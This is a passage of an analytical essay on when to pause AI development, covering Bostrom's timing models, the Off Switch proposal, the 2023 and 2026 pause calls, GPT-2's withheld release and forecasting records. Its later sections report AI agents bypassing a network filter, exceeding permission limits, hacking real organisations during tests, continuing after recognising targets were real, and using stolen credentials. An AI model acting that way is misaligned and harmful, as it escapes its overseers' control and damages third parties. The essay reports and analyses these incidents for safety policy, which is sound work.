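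Either kind of pause can backfire if only some developers take part, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause. A company with a four-month lead that pauses for six months ends up two months behind.

A pause can also lead to a sudden jump afterwards, which people in the field call an overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years while chips and algorithms keep improving. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example in Anthropic's scaling policy, the first run after the ban could use 81 times as much as the last one before it. Developers would be back on the old trend, but would have skipped the intermediate models that might have revealed problems while they were still manageable.

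A ban would probably also slow the growth of effective compute, because companies would have less reason to buy chips and couldn't test new algorithms at full scale. If growth fell to threefold a year, the jump after a two-year pause would be ninefold, and the pause would have delayed AI by one year. Governments could shrink the overhang further by limiting chip production and research, but those limits would make the ban harder to enforce and perhaps harder to end.

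### Building the brakes first

Governments can pause AI development at the best moment, whenever that is, only if they already have the means to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call these means an "Off Switch". Governments would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are, monitor how they are used, have legal authority to shut projects down, and agree in advance how to respond to cheating. Building this capacity would not commit them to using it.

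Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to halt AI development worldwide, in a halt that might last decades. They think that people who doubt the danger of AI takeover should still support preparing for a halt, because the monitoring it requires would also help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They expect a short pause, lasting months or a few years, to allow time to arrange a long moratorium. If the United States had a large lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate. Otherwise, it would have to include China from the start.

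The plan has serious gaps, some of which Barnett and Scher point out. Nobody has produced a detailed design. Chips are convenient to control today because advanced training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them, but better algorithms may reduce the number needed, and more countries may learn to make their own. An Off Switch could therefore become harder to build each year. Whoever controlled it might also abuse it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under their plan, the same as under today's light regulation.

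Still, much of this work doesn't require slowing AI development. Governments can locate chips and train inspectors while development continues, so even someone who wants to save any slowdown for later has reason to support this work now.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the danger of not building superintelligence, whereas most arguments about pausing start from the danger of building it. The paper surprised many readers of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the risk of AI takeover. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

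His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

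(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. More generally, the condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence extended remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60, it would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing that reaches everyone.

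In practice, developers could also wait until AI is safer. In his next model, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and calculates the delay that maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
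|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, the work is soon done. The best delay is also longer if people value distant years less. With an initial risk of 50% and safety improving by 1% a year, adding a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

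Bostrom also calculated the best delay for people who dislike gambling with their lives. If the chance that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for them is 8.4 years. Even after that wait, the chance is still 20.6%, which most people would find far too high.

### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

In those tables, a year of safety work reduces risk by the same proportion whenever it happens. Bostrom drops that assumption in his later models, where he addresses when a pause is most useful. He supposes that once a developer has AGI but hasn't deployed it, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

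At those rates, the first 1.3 years of a pause remove about 48% of the risk, and the next five years remove only another 12% of the original amount. In some of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year before AGI exists, so a 1.3-year delay then would remove about 6%. The same delay removes roughly seven times as much risk if the developer waits until the system exists and can be studied. In the basic scenario, the best pause lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%.

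This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he could also choose how fast AGI arrived, he would often speed it up. If AGI would otherwise be five years away and the initial risk is 20%, his best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause depends on an assumed burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. AI can already do some safety research that is easy to check, which gives the assumption some support. But models increasingly detect tests, and the conceptual questions that worry Greenblatt and Larsen may not be solved by a few months of hard work. If safety improved no faster after AGI arrived than before, there would be no reason to hurry there before pausing. The plan also requires developers to race and then stop, and nobody has yet built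 the Off Switch that would make them stop.

Bostrom adds that developers should set a rule for when to launch rather than a fixed date, launching early if tests go well and waiting if they don't. In one of his scenarios, adding tests lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Such a rule helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

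How a pause comes about matters too. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, though an exemption for national security might push AI development into secret military projects. An international ban would close that loophole but might become permanent. He suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

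### Whose deaths count

A simplified model shows what drives these results. Suppose that *m* is the yearly chance of dying from something other than AI, *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and safety work reduces that risk at a continuous rate *k*. The chance of surviving until a launch at time *t*, and then surviving the launch, is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*)).

The first factor falls as people wait, and the second rises. Another moment's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the launch risk by more than it costs in ordinary deaths. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

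*m* ÷ (*m* + *k*).

Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal model of this kind from 2021. Suppose the launch risk is 30% today and *k* is 0.25, so the risk falls by about 22% a year. The best delay then depends on *m*.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard (*m*) | Launch when risk falls to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old person with 10 years left | 10% | 29% | 2 months |
| The average person alive, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 9% | 5 years |
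| A young person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 6% | 6 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.4% | 17 years |

The last row uses a much lower hazard because it counts only catastrophes that would kill everyone or permanently ruin the future, not individual deaths. Waiting 17 years would raise humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from 70% to 98%. But it would lower the chance that the average person alive today survives the launch from 70% to 65%, because about a third of people alive today would die before then. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about whether a long pause saves lives.

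In this example, someone who gives equal weight to people now alive and to humanity's survival would wait about seven and a half years. The best waiting times for these two priorities differ more when safety progress is slower. If *k* were 0.05, launching immediately would be best for the average person alive, while waiting 55 years would be best for humanity.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the existential risk from natural dangers at about 0.0001% a year, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 0.001% a year each. Delay would then be well worthwhile unless new technologies, such as engineered diseases, add nearly 1% a year. But for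 people now alive, who are assumed to have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the same guesses favour launching immediately. A year's delay would raise their chance of survival by one percentage point through added safety, but lower it by about 1.25 points through ordinary deaths.

Concern for future generations can also be a reason to go faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, so a civilisation accumulates less risk if it passes through the dangerous levels faster. Sending the world back to 1924 might make it safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, so with faster growth the yearly risk may become low sooner.

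This is a good argument against slowing all technology, but a much weaker one against slowing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology at once, including safeguards, and they accept that holding back a particular dangerous technology may be better. They also consider risks that come from developing something new. If each step has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, taking the same steps faster doesn't change the total risk. A pause that lets safety research continue is meant to lower the danger of the next step, and their simplest model doesn't cover that effect.

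### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out future generations, and he leaves the question of which timing would minimise existential risk for later work. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this disclaimer a form of deniability and worries that policymakers and AI executives will take the numbers literally.

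Haggstrom also objects that the paper leaves out consent. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because developers would be imposing the risk on eight billion people who, unlike a surgical patient, had not agreed to it.

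In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives, since many also want their children to flourish and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that love for one's children favours delay but love for one's parents favours speed. That answers part of the objection, but the wish for humanity to continue after one's own death is not offset by any similar reason to hurry.

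Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the ethical assumption practically determines the answer, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he had taken the opposite view in earlier papers, counting all possible future people, and that working out what each view implies is useful. He also doubted that governments care much about people who might exist thousands of years from now. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

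*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends speed more directly. Bostrom argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs saving billions of lives sooner, because a future in space could hold more than 10²³ people. The essay replies that his argument was about losing all intelligent life on Earth, whereas an AI takeover might kill every human but leave intelligent machines behind. Whether that would preserve anything of value depends on what the machines are like, so the reply weakens the argument for delay only for people who would welcome such machines as successors.

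Bostrom also treats death as the worst outcome in his models. A commenter pointed out that superintelligence might let a few powerful people dominate everyone else permanently. If some launches lead to fates worse than death, the break-even risk is lower than the formula gives, and a delay used to prevent such concentrations of power would be worth more.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

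The best-known call for an early pause was the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

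No leading developer agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its schedule rather than agreeing to the letter's request. Google was training its Gemini models by May, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July.

No company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 within the six months. This was something like the gap proposed in the letter, but developers spent it preparing their next models instead of agreeing on safety rules. A delay in releases helps little unless someone uses the time to make AI safer. The letter did help bring the danger to public attention, and MIRI lists AI scientists' warnings that year among the reasons policymakers became interested.

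Bostrom's reasoning implies that a six-month pause in 2023 would have done little for technical safety, because the systems that mattered did not exist yet. This objection is weaker against a pause to build institutions. However, six months was too short to finish a law or treaty, so such a pause would have been useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Calls for a slowdown returned in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, and this time some came from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments.

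The year or two Amodei asked for is close to the 1.3-year delay that works best in Bostrom's phased model when the initial risk is between 20% and 50%. But Bostrom would begin the delay once a developer had AGI, while Amodei wanted the time when companies were still approaching it. Amodei's request makes more sense if today's models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, or if the time is used to work on institutions.

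Competitors responded more favorably than in 2023. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk posted "Dario is right". But the only firm commitment from Anthropic and OpenAI was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow development. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

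The US government was openly hostile to the idea. Within two days of the essay, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later, when he signed the White House accord with six companies, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. But on 25 September his government had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The channel is far from an agreement to halt, though any such agreement would need a way for the two governments to talk.

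### What the companies' pauses achieved

During these debates, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work. Most of these pauses were prompted by incidents rather than by a plan to save delay for when it would help most.

| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks |
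| OpenAI, August | The same attack, and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models breached three organisations during tests | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got around limits on internet access | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date announced |

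OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and described the restart of the larger run in *Path to Astra*. It used the pause to repair isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Bostrom thinks a late pause is for this kind of work, done on real systems that have just misbehaved. But if AI's time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave it only about 8% shorter than otherwise, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work.

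On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's own pause. Any effect on the company's overall speed was small or brief, since METR found in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

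OpenAI's September pause was much broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

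Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do. This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer holding back a finished model because of how it behaved, and no law required the company to do so.

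OpenAI's broad pause has probably ended. In November, the company agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run, and by December Gray Swan was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks in which it acted autonomously. Neither fact shows when OpenAI resumed or which safeguards it had finished by then. OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming and judged whether it was met.

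## What has it cost to act too early, and to wait too long?

The pauses of 2026 mostly came after an AI system had done something alarming. In 2019, OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 before any harm had happened, and many researchers ridiculed it. Developers and forecasters have since been both too early and too late, and a few of these cases have left enough evidence to compare the consequences.

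### GPT-2 and the harms that came later

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and released a version about 8% of its size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model but expected few to do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what it should publish. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one.

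Academic researchers who worked on language were mostly critical. Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that they complained the model was nothing special and OpenAI wanted publicity. Vanya Cohen had helped build an open copy. He argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it, because such models were the best tools for recognising the text they produced.

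In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and giving selected partners early access to the biggest ones. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, from November, reports that people in a Cornell study rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public. Another group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it released the full model.

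Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and later a co-founder of Anthropic, looked back on the decision five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with far better systems and much later than OpenAI had expected. He also thought the harm had been less serious so far. The most disruptive use was churning out low-quality content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

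OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-3, its next model. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and limited how much text the model could write at once, but OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that these limits had little effect on violations. The company stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for purposes including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It discovered these problems by letting people use the model under supervision, which is a good argument against withholding a model whose worst plausible misuse is tolerable.

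OpenAI therefore predicted the kinds of misuse fairly well but their timing badly. It could not have delayed access to such a model until the danger arrived, because copying GPT-2 soon became cheap. Clark estimated, with a generous margin, that training it cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later. He also suspected that withholding it had spurred rivals to build and release similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. If so, the precaution backfired, though nobody can know how many copies would have appeared anyway.

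Delaying the full release of GPT-2 did little direct harm, since most researchers got the full model after nine months. The damage to the reputation of caution has lasted longer. In a 2025 post about its approach to safety, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of more caution than a model's power warranted. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared lessons at each step, just as it now recommended. He wrote on X that the post seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

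### Whether GPT-2 set a useful precedent

For several years, hardly any developers followed OpenAI's example, and they usually added safeguards to a model and then released it. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the company first let people use it online, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

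Anthropic revived the idea in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model produced two in several hundred attempts.

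Those are Anthropic's own figures, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had separately noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly become good. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, though some rejected the most alarming claims.

Experience with GPT-2 probably helped Anthropic a little here. Clark and Dario Amodei both worked on its release and later helped found Anthropic, so the company's leaders had practice giving outsiders access in stages. Clark had also concluded from GPT-2 that strong claims need strong evidence, and that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list of dangers. But Anthropic could demonstrate the danger of Mythos Preview, so it might have withheld the model even without a precedent.

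### A biology trial that settled little

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biology safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models were dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested part of that worry. Models already beat experts on written questions about laboratory work, but an amateur also needs practical skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without mid-2025 AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

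These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could hide a real effect. A 95% confidence interval is consistent with AI raising the completion rate by about seven percentage points, which would roughly double it. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI more than tripled the rate.

The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners. If they had, far more than four people would have finished. That weakens the most alarming reading of the written tests. But the safeguards are meant to stop a rare attacker, such as the one in Karnofsky's example, who may be more able and persistent than the average volunteer. A small effect on most people could also matter if one success might kill thousands.

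The trial doesn't give the precaution much support either. If the AI group had done far better, Anthropic and OpenAI could have said that their caution was right. Instead, they can say only that the danger was uncertain when they acted and remains somewhat uncertain. Their decision was reasonable if the safeguards' drawbacks were small compared with the harm they might prevent, but the trial did not measure this.

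No public trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models. METR's time horizons have lengthened several-fold since mid-2025, so the trial's result may already be out of date. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the trial is a good reason not to assume that better scores on computer tasks mean better work in a laboratory.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

People who warn early can also lose credibility, as Ord fears will happen over *AI 2027*. The scenario reached far beyond specialists, reportedly including US Vice President JD Vance among its readers. Many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction, but its authors intended something less definite. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they had tried to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Its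 dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario, warned readers that the date was uncertain with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title named one year, and that is probably what readers will remember. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a clarification of how its forecasts had changed, partly to correct misunderstandings.

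The AI Futures Project also checked its own scenario, AI 2027, in more detail than most forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which the project later revised to about 75%. If the pace stayed constant, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive in about May 2028 at 65%, or December 2027 at 75%. On that evidence, the scenario's date for such an event was about 8 to 13 months too early.

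The overall grade combines very different results. Company revenue was ahead of the scenario. The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up programmers, and one author told Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about the starting level. A METR study published after *AI 2027* had found that AI tools slowed some programmers down, and AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. The grading also covers only the scenario's opening, in which AI improves roughly along existing trends. The more dramatic claim, that AI then rapidly accelerates its own development, had barely been tested by the end of 2025.

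### The charge that short timelines pay

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that short timelines might spread because they bring in money and attention. Her example was the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the human brain. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, predicted success within ten years. The project received about €1.3 billion, though by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

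She was also suspicious of secrecy. She had told an acquaintance about a group that expected AI soon but would not say why, because sharing its reasons might help someone build it sooner. He replied that this was a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

One reader answered that "scam" was the wrong word for honest but unconsciously biased reasoning. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He added that a forecaster's bias doesn't prove the opposite forecast right.

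That reply is correct but incomplete, because nonprofits raise money too, and a charity that works on AI risk will find donors more easily if the risk seems close. Conversely, a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if legislators believe that dangerous AI is decades away. Jessica Taylor's argument is therefore a good reason to discount confident claims from people who gain by them, whichever date they favour.

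Her point about secrecy has become more important. Outsiders who read METR's redacted findings on Anthropic are in much the same position as her acquaintance, except that METR has seen the evidence and the outsiders can judge METR's record.

### Forecasts that were wrong in both directions

Forecasters have a poor record on AI even when they have nothing to gain. *How we're predicting AI* examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

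More recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts of progress over the course of 2025 were too optimistic overall. Its author didn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result.

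The table also includes some forecasts by individuals. Musk's comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, which collected predictions and later judged them, and Kokotajlo's come from a 2021 blog post that established his reputation as a forecaster.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: language models might soon produce fake news and spam on a large scale | This came mostly with much better models, years later | Too early |
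| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI beats people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | About three years too late |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI-written propaganda increases | It had not done so by April 2025 | Too early |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal in mathematics by 2025 | July 2025 | Too late |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge | Too early |
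| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later 75% | Too early |

In several of these cases, AI took less time than people expected to master well-defined contests, and more time to harm society. This makes sense, because criminals and propagandists need cheap, convenient tools as well as a capable model. Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by asking what an organisation as skilled as itself could do with GPT-2. But there are only a few cases, and the forecasts for 2025 don't fit the pattern, so assuming that harm will always lag behind ability would be risky.

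Underestimating progress has done harm that is harder to see than a failed prediction. Open Philanthropy can now make the technical safety grants that Berger regretted delaying, but researchers have lost years in which they might have learned from earlier models.

### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

Waiting did more visible damage in 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest breaches dated back to April.

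The models were doing exercises that required them to find hidden information on an imaginary company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. One imaginary company had the same name as a real website, so Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

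Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. The third model, the newest, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic found this cautiously encouraging, but accepted that three uncontrolled incidents could not show a trend.

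The dates are the most useful evidence on the effects of waiting. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It told the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Once the company knew what to look for, it found in two days what it had missed for about three months. It says that real-time monitoring or a careful check of the internet connections could have revealed the problem sooner. If it had discovered the first breach in April, it would have had a chance to prevent any later ones.

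Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, so other developers may have caused breaches that remain undiscovered. The case also shows the value of prompt disclosure, since Anthropic looked for breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's advice to clients, cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but says the risk is no longer hypothetical.

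A similar delay occurred in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't receive a report about it until September. Those dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was slow to discover the access or slow to report it. A legal deadline for reporting incidents, like New York's 72 hours, would fix only slow reporting, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring.

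### Which mistakes could be undone

The early precautions were mostly easy to reverse. OpenAI later released GPT-2 in full, and a developer can loosen a biology filter that turns out to be too strict. But such safeguards do cause problems while they are in place, as Hugging Face found in July when similar ones hindered its defence.

Lost credibility takes longer to repair than a faulty filter. If a forecaster is wrong about 2027, people may be less willing in 2030 to listen to that forecaster, or to others who gave similar warnings more carefully. Clark worries even more about new government powers, because he thinks governments rarely give power back. In 2024 he therefore opposed ideas such as licences for AI developers, but he still wanted governments to measure AI's capabilities and effects, as OpenAI had recommended in its GPT-2 announcement. Clark had a stake in the matter, since his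 company would have needed such a licence, but his distinction is sensible because a government can stop measuring much more easily than it can close an agency.

The problems discovered late caused harm that was only partly reversible. A company can replace stolen passwords and remove malicious software, but it can't make copied data private again. Judged by reversibility, the documented cases support acting early, at least with measures that take few resources, such as monitoring, checks of test environments and staged access. They provide much less evidence about more demanding measures, because none of the early precautions here was very demanding.

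### Why the record is hard to read

It is hard to tell a precaution that worked from one that was never needed. Suppose 100 models would each have a 5% chance of causing serious harm without a safeguard, and all of them have one that always works. None will cause serious harm. Observers who think the safeguard made no difference will be right in about 95 cases, and they will have no way to identify the other five.

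The best way to find out whether a precaution prevented harm is to compare cases with and without it. GPT-2 offers a rough comparison, because people could download Cohen's copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. If the model had been very dangerous, the copy should have caused trouble, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that it did. This suggests that there was no disaster because GPT-2 was fairly harmless, not because OpenAI withheld it. But OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

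Excessive caution can also do harm that nobody records. If a filter blocks a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist may give up, and no one will know what the answer would have led to. So the visible evidence leaves out some of precaution's successes and harms, as well as undetected breaches.

We can't tell from a handful of cases how often caution is worthwhile. The reporting duty in the earlier example was worth having if the danger was more than 5% likely. If society took five precautions of that kind and none turned out to be needed, the true share that are needed could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take 59 unnecessary precautions in a row to show that the share was below 5%, and even that assumes the cases are independent and alike.

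Most of the cases here involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and several of the same people appear in more than one, so the cases aren't independent. They are also the cases that attracted attention, usually because something went wrong or somebody looked foolish, so they aren't representative. The stakes were modest in all of them. The record so far has no example of the worst mistake in either direction, which would be a developer acting too late to prevent an AI takeover, or a government banning advanced AI too soon and keeping a valuable technology from the world for decades.
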